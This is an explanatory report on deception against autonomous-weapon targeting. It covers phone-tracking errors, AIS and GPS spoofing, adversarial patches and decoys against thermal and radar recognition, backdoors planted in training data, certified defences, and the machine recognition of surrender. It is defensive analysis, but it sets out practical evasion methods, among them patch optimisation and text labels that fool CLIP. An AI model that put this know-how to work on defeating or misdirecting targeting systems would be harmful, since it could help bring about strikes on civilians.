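Phone tracking has a longer record. A mobile network identifies a SIM card by sending it a challenge, which the card answers using a secret key, much as an IFF transponder does. The network also receives the handset's serial number. The operator can therefore be quite sure which SIM is connected and roughly where it is. To target a person with this information, analysts must also assume that the SIM still belongs to the person they have linked to it and that this person is carrying the phone.

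A US air strike in northern Afghanistan on 2 September 2010 shows how these assumptions can fail. *The Takhar Attack* (Clark, 2011), an investigation for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, found that US forces had been tracking a phone they believed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban deputy governor, was using under the alias Zabet Amanullah. Amanullah was a different man, a former Taliban commander who was campaigning for his nephew in a parliamentary election. The strike killed him and nine others. A researcher later found Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him. US officers maintained that the two were one person, and told Clark that they had targeted the telephones, not the name.

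Nobody had faked anything in that case, but people who expect to be tracked can cause the same mistake on purpose. In *The NSA's Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program* (Scahill and Greenwald, 2014), a former US drone operator says that some Taliban leaders mixed their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and left with different ones. This is one anonymous account, but the method needs no technical skill. Giving the phone to a relative or a driver would work too. Each SIM still passes the network's test, so better cryptography would not help. A weapon that homes in on a phone would need other evidence, such as a sighting of the person, to show who is carrying it.

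### Ships and aircraft

Ships broadcast their identity through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Each message gives an identity number and position, which nearby ships and shore stations can read. Since the messages carry no proof of origin, anyone with a suitable transmitter can send another ship's number or report a ship where there is none.

In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa, as Sutton (2021) reported in *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified Near Russian Black Sea Naval Base*. A weapon that relied on AIS alone to find either warship could have mistaken a civilian vessel at the false position for its target.

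In more recent cases, ships have faked their positions to hide from attack. On 27 August 2026, the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop appeared near the Bosporus and, at the same time, about 800 km away along the Turkish coast. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) reports that analysts think Russia's "shadow fleet" of oil tankers is now faking positions to escape Ukrainian drones as well as sanctions. FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026) describes unusual coordination. This spoofing is happening in a real war, but the reports don't show that it has ever misled a drone. The Pirop's false position was easy to notice because the ship appeared in two places at once. A tanker that sent only the false position would be harder to catch without radar or satellite images.

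An AIS message can also support a false nationality when the transmitter is working as intended, because the ship's registration is fraudulent. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization has identified 587 ships sailing under fraudulent registrations.

Aircraft use a similar system called ADS-B, in which each aircraft broadcasts its address, callsign and position, also without authentication. Ground stations can check a broadcast against radar, or compare its arrival times at several receivers to work out where it came from. A small munition with one antenna can do little of this.

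The evidence that aircraft can be faked comes mainly from the laboratory. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking an aircraft collision avoidance system (TCAS)*, describes a proposed attack that uses false transponder signals to make an airliner's collision-avoidance system detect an aircraft that isn't there. Laskov notes that neither the talk about the attack nor the 2020 paper behind it mentions a live test. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, demonstrated such attacks on real equipment in a laboratory. The text messages that pilots and controllers exchange also have weak authentication. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, warns that someone could send fake messages cancelling flight clearances.

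### False positions from satellite navigation

Many false AIS and ADS-B positions come from crews who don't know they are broadcasting them. Both systems normally take their position from a satellite-navigation receiver, so if someone spoofs the receiver, they transmit the wrong location. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) describes Georgia Tech research that found 22 areas of GPS spoofing around the world. One was the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025. *367,000-Ship Study Finds Global GPS Spoofing, Red Sea Activity Before Grounding* (Waqas, 2026) reports that spoofing there began months earlier, which makes it a plausible but unproven cause of the grounding.

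EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites one working group's estimate that 41,000 flights were spoofed in one month. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* lists the Middle East, Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and the Baltic as current hot spots. It adds that US regulators lack real-time monitoring, so they can investigate incidents only after someone reports them.

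A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Each arrival time gives the distance to one satellite. The real signals are very faint when they arrive, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations whose timing is slightly wrong. The receiver then calculates a consistent but false position.

An autonomous weapon can turn that error into a mistake about its target. Suppose it places an object on its map by adding the object's measured offset, r, to its own calculated position. If the true position is p and spoofing adds an error e, the weapon places the object at

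(p + e) + r = (p + r) + e

If spoofing makes a weapon miscalculate its own position, the calculated position of everything it detects shifts by the same amount. For example, if a hospital is 600 metres east of an ammunition depot and the weapon calculates that it is 600 metres west of its true position, it will place the hospital at the depot's coordinates, even if its camera is working perfectly. The same error moves the edges of any zone to which the user has confined the weapon, so a civilian road outside the zone can be treated as inside it.

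Spoofing has already been used against weapons in war. Ukrainian officials said in 2024 that false satellite signals had sent Russian Shahed attack drones off course, some of them into Belarus. Most of those drones fly to fixed coordinates, so this is good evidence that spoofing can change where a weapon goes. It's weaker evidence that anyone can steer one onto a *chosen* building, which would require knowing the weapon's position and closely controlling the error the false signals cause.

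Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which an enemy can't forge without the key, though rebroadcasting them with a delay may still cause errors. A weapon can also check the movement implied by satellite signals against its own motion sensors. This makes a sudden 600-metre jump obvious, but a slow drift may stay within the sensors' accumulated error. Near the target, some weapons match camera images against a stored map or a picture of the target instead of using satellite signals, so an enemy has to fool the vision software.

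## How machine vision recognises vehicles and how it is fooled

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and identifies objects in images from a camera, a thermal sensor or a radar. Most current ATR uses neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Engineers do not write the rule that separates a tank from a tractor, and the rule is hard to extract from the trained network, so the network may be relying on something in the image other than the tank.

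### From image to decision

Suppose a drone photographs a field with one vehicle in it. A detector draws a box around each region that may contain an object and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. A classifier then computes a raw score, z, for every class it knows, such as tank, truck and tractor, and converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for tractor give shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The largest share is the confidence score. If the user has set a threshold of, say, 80%, the software reports a tank. Many detectors do both steps in one network.

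The 84% only compares "tank" with the other classes on the network's list, so it is not the probability that the vehicle is a tank. If the vehicle is a combine harvester and the list has no class for it, the shares still add up to 100%, and one of them may pass the threshold. As with voices, a higher threshold reduces false identifications but misses more real targets, and it doesn't help when the network gives a wrong class a high score.

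### Thermal and radar images

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which depends on more than temperature. A surface at absolute temperature T emits

j = εσT⁴

where σ is a constant and ε, the emissivity, depends on the material. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, give emissivities of about 0.15 for polished aluminium and 0.90 for industrial ceramics. At the same temperature, the ceramic emits six times as much radiation and looks much hotter. A crew can therefore change a vehicle's thermal image without heating or cooling anything.

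In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an aircraft or satellite sends microwave pulses from successive points along its path, and a computer combines the echoes into an image. SAR works at night and through cloud and smoke. But Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that people find SAR images hard to read. Users therefore depend on software to interpret them and may struggle to catch its mistakes. A vehicle's radar image also changes a lot with the viewing angle, because a metal corner that reflects strongly in one direction can be almost invisible from another.

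### Scarce data and learned shortcuts

Neural networks need many labelled images for training, and images of military vehicles are scarce. Radar flights are expensive, labelling takes expertise, and armed forces keep much of their data secret. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), more than half of the studies on automatic target recognition by radar still rely on MSTAR, a set of images that US military researchers collected of ten vehicles in the 1990s. Liu and colleagues released a much larger set, but its 40 vehicle types are all civilian.

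Ordinary photographs are also in short supply. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, mainly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 24 photographs of each of 15 military vehicles. They found usable pictures of camouflaged vehicles for only seven. Developers can simulate images from 3D models instead, but *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) warns that the vehicles a radar scans in operations may differ significantly from the models.

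When the training images come from only a few places, a network can learn to identify vehicles by their surroundings. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this by blanking out the vehicle and leaving only a strip of ground around the edge of the image. On the MSTAR dataset, the network's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could still identify most vehicles because the training and test images share ground clutter.

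The newer ATRNet-STAR images include several kinds of scene, so researchers can measure the effect of changing the background. Shaya's network identified 96.8% of vehicles in scenes like those it had trained on, but only 22.8% in new scenes. Deleting the background from the images raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%, so some of the network's errors there came from relying on the background. A network pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

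Changing the radar's angle also makes recognition worse. Shaya trained networks on images from some depression angles (how far below the horizontal the radar points) and tested them on images from others.

| Gap to the nearest training angle | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71–89%, depending on the training angles |
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Adding missing viewing angles for some vehicles can make the network worse at recognising the others. With a 45° gap in the training images of every vehicle, the network identified 22.4% of the test images. When Shaya added images from the missing angles for most of the vehicles, accuracy on the rest fell to 9.0%, because the network mistook most of them for vehicles it had seen from those angles. A military with good radar images of enemy tanks and few of local farm machinery could face the same problem.

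These figures overstate the danger to civilians in one respect. Telling 40 vehicle models apart is harder than telling tanks from trucks, and confusing two models of van does not mean mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one. However, nobody tried to deceive the network in any of these tests.

### Camouflage and decoys

Camouflage works on both people and machines. Stein and colleagues scored their detector by mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that combines naming the vehicle correctly with drawing an accurate box around it. The score fell from 86.6 on bare vehicles to 56.8 on vehicles under branches, netting or special camouflage covers. Most of these vehicles were close to the camera and still clearly visible. The detector mainly had trouble telling vehicle types apart once the covering had broken up their outlines.

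Stein and colleagues then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs. This raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without hurting performance on bare ones. Adding plain black bars to the training images instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles. A force that knows roughly how its enemy conceals vehicles can recover some, but not all, of the loss this way.

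Decoys are a form of spoofing. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers. A senior Ukrainian official told the newspaper that the replicas had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had found the replicas and passed on their positions. People were presumably watching the drone video, so the case shows that decoys can fool an ordinary targeting process, but not how an autonomous weapon would have performed.

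Simple objects can also confuse software. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise the aircraft.

Decoys take more work to build as the enemy adds sensors. Plywood and paint may be enough to fool a camera, but fooling a thermal sensor may require a heater where the engine should be, and fooling radar may require metal. If a decoy reproduces a tank's appearance, heat and radar signature, better recognition software will make the weapon more likely to mistake it for a tank.

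### Adversarial examples

A decoy tank looks like a tank to a person. An adversarial example, an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, need not look like anything in particular. In the basic version, an attacker takes an image x with the true label y and searches for a change d that solves

maximise L(f(x + d), y), with |dᵢ| ≤ b for every pixel i

Here f is the network, b is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from y. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

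The bound b on the change to each pixel can be very small because images have so many pixels. For a small change, the loss rises by about Σgᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the change to pixel i and gᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to that pixel. The attacker raises the loss most by shifting every pixel by the full b in whichever direction increases it, which adds about b × Σ|gᵢ|. Each pixel contributes almost nothing, but a 128 × 128 image has 16,384 pixels, so the sum can be enough to change the label without a person noticing any difference.

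An enemy usually can't edit the images a weapon processes, but can put a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, in view of its camera. The patch can use any colours the printer can produce, but it has to fit on a vehicle's roof or door.

A pattern computed for one photograph tends to fail when the camera moves. The remedy, expectation over transformation, is to maximise the *average* loss over many viewing conditions t:

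maximise E[L(f(t(x, d)), y)], averaged over t

To design a pattern that fools an image classifier, a computer simulates the pattern at random angles, distances and light levels, averages the loss, adjusts the pattern and repeats. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok developed this method in 2017 and used it to 3D-print a toy turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most viewpoints. They had full access to the classifier, but the turtle showed that a solid object could keep fooling a network as the camera moved around it.

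Designing a decal to work on average across many conditions makes it less effective in any one of them. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured this loss in simulation. When a separate printable decal was fitted to each of 24 aerial images, the attack succeeded on all 24. A single decal designed to work on every vehicle, at every height and position, succeeded on 41.7% of the same images.

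### What happens outside the computer

Recent tests on aerial, infrared and radar recognition come closer to military conditions than the turtle test did. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) and *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) both tested patterns on real cars.

| Test | Object | Viewing distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
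| Woo and Lee | Paper panels on three cars' roofs, or strips on the ground around them | About 40 m and 60 m | Average confidence fell to 20–75% of normal |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Decals on two die-cast model cars | Equivalent of 21–49 m | No success in 21 attempts |
| Long and colleagues | 1.2 m foam boards on car roofs, filmed in visible light and infrared | 10–100 m | Cars mostly went undetected; no overall success rate |
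| Lemeire and colleagues | Four metal reflectors on and near a vehicle, simulated only | 4.5–5 km | 69.1% of images misclassified that the network had got right before |

Woo and Lee's percentages measure how far the software's confidence falls, not how often it misses a car. If a car normally scores 0.9, the strongest result would bring it down to 0.18 and the weakest to 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would miss the car in the first case and still detect it in the second. In digital tests, strips around the car worked best, cutting confidence by 85.5%, against 72.6% for a roof panel. On real cars outdoors, the roof panel generally did better, probably because it moves with the car, whereas small errors in laying out the strips spoil their effect.

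Shrestha and colleagues' decals failed in all 21 attempts, but the test was too small to show that printing made them less effective. The true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, since at that rate 21 straight failures would occur about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.133)²¹ ≈ 0.05), and their simulation had predicted 12.1%. For one of the models, the decal's simulated success rate when seen from almost directly above fell from 69% at 19–30 m to 4% at 50–63 m, where the camera could no longer resolve the fine pattern.

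Shrestha and colleagues also put a plain object of the same size on each simulated vehicle for comparison. With object detectors, the plain object alone accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the patterns' apparent success. Without such a control, researchers may attribute to a pattern an effect that any plain object of that size would have had.

"Real-world" tests vary widely in realism. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used cars at 1:24 scale, while *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) covered a full-size Audi in camouflage. Many patterns would be impractical in the field. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that they often stand out to people or need colours that are hard to produce with real pigments and textiles. It proposes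 patterns that use a fixed palette and look more like existing military camouflage.

#### Infrared

Patterns that fool ordinary cameras don't automatically work on thermal cameras, which don't record colour. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce the textures of these patterns. Long and colleagues got round this by using sunlight. Black surfaces absorb about 90% of it and white ones about 20%, so a coloured board in the sun develops a matching pattern of warm and cool patches. The team measured how printed colours appear to a thermal camera and designed one pattern to fool both kinds of camera.

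Their own heat equation suggests a limit. It gives the surface temperature as

T = (αG/(εσ) + T_air⁴)^¼

where α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs and G is the strength of the sunlight. At night G is zero, so every colour settles at the air temperature and the thermal pattern should disappear. The patch that Huang and colleagues propose avoids this by combining materials with different emissivities, which need no sunlight. They tested it only in simulation. Success rates for infrared attacks are also hard to compare, since *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) found that earlier researchers had used inconsistent tests.

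#### Radar

Against radar, the attacker can use corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles, which send a strong echo back towards the radar. Four reflectors in random positions fooled Lemeire and colleagues' network 7.4% of the time. When a computer chose the positions, four reflectors fooled it 69.1% of the time and eight fooled it 82.2% of the time. A single reflector fooled it in up to 99.2% of cases if the attacker knew exactly which direction the radar would come from.

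Lemeire and colleagues stress that nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a flying radar. The attacker needs accurate estimates of the radar's specifications and must position each reflector precisely. If the vehicle moves, a crew may have to realign the reflectors. The simulation also left out shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. The fooling rate counts every wrong label equally, whether the network mistakes a tank for a bulldozer or for another type of tank.

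#### Unknown models

Attackers do best when they have a copy of the target network. Without one, they can design a pattern against a similar network and hope that it also works on the target. In Long and colleagues' digital tests, patterns succeeded 57–70% of the time against the detector they were designed for and 45–57% against others. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that success drops steeply when the target network is very different from the one the attacker used.

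Secrecy therefore gives some protection, but that protection may not last, because an enemy who recovers an intact munition can obtain its network as well as its IFF keys. Replacing the network is harder than changing a key, because a new network trained on the same scarce images may have many of the same weaknesses.

Most of these physical tests measured whether the system failed to detect a vehicle, an error that mainly hurts the weapon's user. The turtle is an example of the error that endangers civilians, in which the system mistakes a harmless object for a weapon. In principle, someone could put a pattern on a stranger's truck that makes the system classify it as a rocket launcher, which would also raise the question of who is legally responsible. None of the field tests here attempted this. It is probably harder than hiding a vehicle, because the pattern has to produce one particular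 answer instead of just suppressing the right one.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns target a network that has already been trained. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples the network learns from, for instance by labelling pictures of one side's trucks as civilian. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning, in which the attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images and gives them a false label. The network learns to produce that label whenever the trigger appears, but classifies other images normally.

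*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector, which mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a small sticker. The researchers had trained the detector to make this mistake, so they didn't need to search for an existing weakness. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the test images don't contain the pattern that triggers it.

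The shortage of military images makes this risk harder to avoid, because developers fill the gap with public photographs, generated images and networks trained by other organisations. Stein and colleagues, for example, started from a detector pre-trained on several large public collections and took their camouflaged test pictures from the web. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with this material, and there is no confirmed public case of a backdoor in a weapon. A developer can reduce the risk by controlling where the data come from, but has to do so before training begins.

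### Technical defences

The most direct defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. In adversarial training, a computer finds the worst change to each training image within the bound b, then adjusts the network to classify the altered image correctly:

minimise over f: E[ max L(f(x + d), y) ], with |dᵢ| ≤ b

This helps, but it makes the network worse at ordinary recognition. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares such networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with attacks limited to changing each pixel by at most 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The networks classify 26–64% of images correctly under attack and 50–84% without one, while an undefended reference network reaches 93.58% without attack. The attack figures come from trying known attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A printed patch is not held to this limit, because it can turn a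 white pixel black.

Researchers evaluate certified defences by proof instead of by trial attacks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one such defence, a 2022 method called PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image with blank masks in two rounds.

1. The software classifies the image many times, each time with one mask in a different position. The positions ensure that at least one mask hides the whole patch.
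2. If all the answers agree, the software accepts them, because at least one comes from an image with no visible patch.
3. If they disagree, the software adds a second mask to the disputed images. The answer from the patch-free image stays the same wherever the second mask goes. An answer that the patch caused changes once the second mask covers the patch.

This defence works only if the network can still recognise the object with any two masks over the image. Researchers check this on clean test images. If an image passes, no patch up to the assumed size can change its label. The share of images that pass is the certified accuracy.

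On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images with two networks, because the networks had not been trained to recognise partly covered signs. Training them on masked images raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. Each image needed 666 runs of the network, a heavy computing load for a small munition that must classify a target within seconds.

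The proof covers only patches up to the assumed size. *CertMask* (2025), which presents a newer method of the same kind, tests patches covering 1–3% of an ImageNet picture. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that certified accuracy falls almost linearly as the patch grows. Long and colleagues' boards covered about 30% of the vehicle seen from above. If the software crops its image to the vehicle, the boards fill far more than 2% of that image, and camouflage over the whole vehicle fills even more.

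Certified accuracy is also an average over test images whose true labels the researchers know. A weapon in the field has neither a clean image nor a true label, so it can't determine whether its current target is one of the certified 62%. The proof also doesn't make a label true, since a network may classify a plywood tank as a tank with any two masks in place, even without an adversarial patch.

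Comparing sensors can catch some attacks that these methods miss. In Long and colleagues' digital tests, a pattern designed without their model of infrared succeeded 41.3% of the time against the visible-light detector and 20.7% against the infrared one. Requiring both detectors to agree would have caught some of those attacks. But the pattern designed for both sensors succeeded 69.2% and 73.8% of the time respectively, so a thermal camera adds much less protection against an enemy who has planned for it. Radar probably complements a camera better, since a foam board should have little effect on a radar echo. How much a second sensor reduces errors depends on whether one trick can defeat both (calculated in the section on error rates).

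The designer still has to choose what the weapon does when its sensors disagree. If it holds fire, an enemy can protect a real tank by fooling either sensor. If it attacks when only one sensor identifies a target, an enemy can get a civilian vehicle hit by fooling either one.

Woo and Lee suggest, but did not test, comparing successive video frames, because a patch that suppresses detection in one frame may produce odd results across several. This method should work better against an imperfect pattern than against a good decoy, which looks the same in every frame.

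### Are vision-language models harder to fool?

Vision-language models learn from images and text together, so a user can describe a target in words instead of supplying labelled photographs. Researchers have begun applying them to military recognition. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) envisages an assistant that helps analysts with radar images. Such models might resist deception better, because they train on far more varied pictures and can use context. For example, a model that can reason about the scene could detect that a tank on soft ground has left no tracks and may be a dummy.

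The evidence gives little support for this hope, although it comes mostly from older and smaller models. In Stein and colleagues' camouflage test, ordinary camouflage cut the score of Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts text descriptions, by 30 points. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals against other networks, but in simulation the decals also had appreciable success against CLIPSeg, which finds objects from a text prompt. In Shaya's early tests on MSTAR, general features from CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, and from a radar version of it did much worse than networks trained for the task.

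Training vision models on language also creates a new weakness, because a model can classify an object by the words written on it. OpenAI researchers showed in 2021 that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Trying the same attack by writing "ambulance" on a truck would take no knowledge of the network and no optimisation.

Today's largest models are far more capable than CLIP, but no one seems to have publicly tested them against patterns or decoys on military vehicles. They also need more computing power than a small munition can carry. A weapon could send its images by radio to a large model on the ground, but an enemy can jam the link.

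## How uniforms, conduct and surrender are recognised and imitated

Software that targets people has to recognise what they are doing as well as what they look like. A soldier can drop a rifle, raise both hands and become a protected person within seconds, while wearing the same clothes and giving off the same heat. Software that targets tanks can rely mostly on shape, which does not change when the crew stops shooting. People are also harder to recognise than vehicles because they are smaller, and they crouch, carry things and stand in front of one another.

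### When fighters must be recognisable

Article 44 of Additional Protocol I requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and the preparations for it, and regular soldiers normally do so by wearing uniform. Article 44(3) makes an exception for when an armed fighter cannot stand out from civilians, as may happen to guerrillas in occupied territory. Such a fighter keeps combatant status by carrying weapons openly during each engagement and while visible to the enemy when deploying for an attack.

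A guerrilla walking home after an attack may lawfully look like anyone else, so a sensor may have nothing to detect for much of the time. A fighter who breaks the rule loses the right to prisoner-of-war status if captured at the time, but doesn't become a civilian. A missing uniform is therefore weak evidence that someone is a civilian, although the presumption of civilian status still applies in cases of doubt. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that an openly carried weapon isn't necessarily easy to see.

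Where fighters wear no uniform, *Bombs, Bots* recommends holding fire until a person takes a direct part in the fighting. For a machine, it simplifies this test to whether the person is armed and, if so, is using the weapon in a way that makes them a target, such as aiming it at friendly troops. *Bombs, Bots* acknowledges that the simplified test misses lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone, and people who plant bombs.

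This rule is sensible because most of its errors result in someone not being attacked. But it can fail where civilians keep guns for protection. A farmer who aims at armed strangers in the dark because he thinks they are thieves would meet the test even though he has not joined the war.

Uniforms help less when both sides dress alike. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides have worn coloured tape on their arms, legs and helmets to tell each other apart. Anyone can buy the tape, and a thermal camera does not record its colour. Civilians also wear surplus army jackets, especially in poor or cold places.

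### What a sensor can measure

| Cue | What a sensor measures | What it leaves open | How someone could imitate or hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Colour, pattern, outline of a helmet or vest | Whether the wearer is a fighter, a medic or a civilian | Wearing the other side's tape, or civilian clothes |
| Carried object | Length, shape, radar echo | Whether it is a weapon, and why the person has it | Carrying a dummy rifle, or covering a real one |
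| Pose | Positions of the joints | Why the person is in that position | Raising the hands, or lying still |
| Gait | Rhythm and length of steps | Whether a limp comes from a wound or a heavy load | Limping |
| Movement | Speed, direction, distance from others | Whether people are attacking, fleeing or helping someone | Walking among civilians |
| Heat | Surface temperature and body outline | Whose side the person is on, and often whether they are conscious | Covering up with insulating material, or heating a dummy |

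Combining cues helps with some of these gaps. *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, an article about surrender by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), suggests that a weapon could label every human-sized heat source as an enemy soldier if it is within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. This rule would exclude most unarmed people. But even if both sensors worked perfectly, it would include armed civilians, police officers, medics with pistols and anyone standing next to a soldier.

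Profiles based on appearance can also put some civilians at more risk than others. The British organisation Article 36 points to US drone strikes on groups of men whose identities were unknown but who matched a pattern associated with terrorism. Critics of those strikes argue that such profiles weaken the protection of civilian men of military age.

### Recognising weapons and poses from the air

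The size of a person in the image limits every visual method. If a camera looks straight down from height h, with a field of view θ and n pixels across the image, each pixel covers a width on the ground of

w = 2h × tan(θ/2) / n

At 100 metres, each pixel of a camera with a 60° field of view and 1,920 pixels across covers about 6 cm. A 90 cm rifle held horizontally across the view is then 15 pixels long, and its barrel is narrower than one pixel. At 300 metres the rifle is only 5 pixels long, as it would be at 100 metres on a thermal camera with the same field of view and 640 pixels across. If the first camera zooms in to a 10° view at 100 metres, each pixel covers about 0.9 cm, but the camera then sees a strip only 17 metres wide and can miss people just outside it.

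People make the same mistakes with small objects. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* describes an incident in Afghanistan in which US soldiers saw women and girls cutting grass and mistook their sickles for guns. The soldiers also assumed the grass-cutters were men, because they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one of them and injured four.

Trabucco and Heller argue that a machine might eventually do better than people here, since it isn't frightened or tired. They also cite an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to mistake other people's objects for guns. A machine wouldn't have that bias, but it could acquire a similar one if nearly every long object in its training images were a rifle.

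They support their optimism by citing a commercial scanner that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95% accuracy. The scanner uses a fixed sensor, and people pass close to it through a doorway or turnstile. Its accuracy there is weak evidence of how well a moving drone could find a partly hidden rifle from 100 metres away.

Uniform recognition has even less public evidence behind it. *Bombs, Bots* states that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, but gives no error rate.

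To recognise a pose, software first estimates where the joints are and then classifies their arrangement. A simple rule for surrender might be that both wrists are above the shoulders, but someone waving, climbing a wall or carrying a box overhead would also fit. Arms raised straight up are hard to make out from directly overhead, where the hands appear close to the head, and a drone off to one side gets a better view.

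UAV-Human, a dataset that Li and colleagues released in 2021, gives some idea of how hard it is to detect a person's posture from a drone. It contains drone footage of 119 volunteers performing 155 everyday activities. The better of two standard pose estimators scored about 57 out of 100 at locating their joints. Newer software probably does better, but the volunteers weren't hiding, wearing camouflage or lying in a trench. There appear to be no published error rates through 2026 for recognising surrender or wounds from a drone in combat.

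*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes training such a system on ordinary and thermal video to distinguish wounded or surrendering people from soldiers lying in wait. The paper reports no tests. Its sample pictures come from YouTube videos of drone attacks, which would be hard to label as training data. Nobody examined most of the people in such videos, so annotators would have to guess whether a motionless soldier was wounded, dead or pretending, and a network trained on their labels would learn to repeat those guesses.

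Clothing can also carry adversarial patterns like those that researchers have tested on vehicles.

### Sparrow's argument about surrender

Sparrow argues that recognising surrender ultimately means recognising an intention. A person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control. They also intend the enemy to notice this, and intend to make it so obvious that failing to notice would be unreasonable. When the person really intends to stop fighting, giving the signal is itself the act of surrender, and it changes them from a lawful target into a protected person.

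Surrender signals depend on the setting, which makes it harder to program a weapon to recognise them. According to Sparrow, a tank crew typically surrenders by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out onto or beside the tank. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag. Aircraft fighting each other have no widely accepted way to surrender.

Even infantry surrender signals vary within one war. *About the project*, from Ukraine's official surrender programme I Want to Live, tells Russian soldiers to discard their weapons, raise their hands, hold up a white cloth if possible and shout that they surrender. Dovidka.info's *How a Russian Soldier Can Surrender* tells Ukrainians from occupied territory who end up in the Russian army to take out the magazine and hang the weapon over the left shoulder, barrel down, before raising their empty hands. Software that treats only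 unarmed people as surrendering would reject this second signal. The rule that combines heat with a firearm's radar echo would label the person an enemy soldier.

Soldiers can also fake surrender. If a weapon spares everyone who raises their hands, soldiers can raise them whenever it appears and start fighting again when it leaves. Sparrow argues that the weapon would therefore need to distinguish real surrenders from false ones, which is much harder than recognising the gesture. One difficulty is that a soldier who has faked surrender once may mean it the next time.

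Two replies reject the premise that a machine has to judge intentions. *Bombs, Bots* points out that Article 41 protects a person who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, which puts the burden on that person and not on the attacker. The recognised gestures also make it harder to fight, since someone with empty raised hands can't fire a rifle. Trabucco and Heller similarly argue that a machine only has to recognise certain acts, such as raising a white flag. They expect machines to be well able to do this eventually, if they can't already. *Bombs, Bots* cites reports about South Korean sentry guns as evidence that some systems can do it now, though these are product claims and not published test results.

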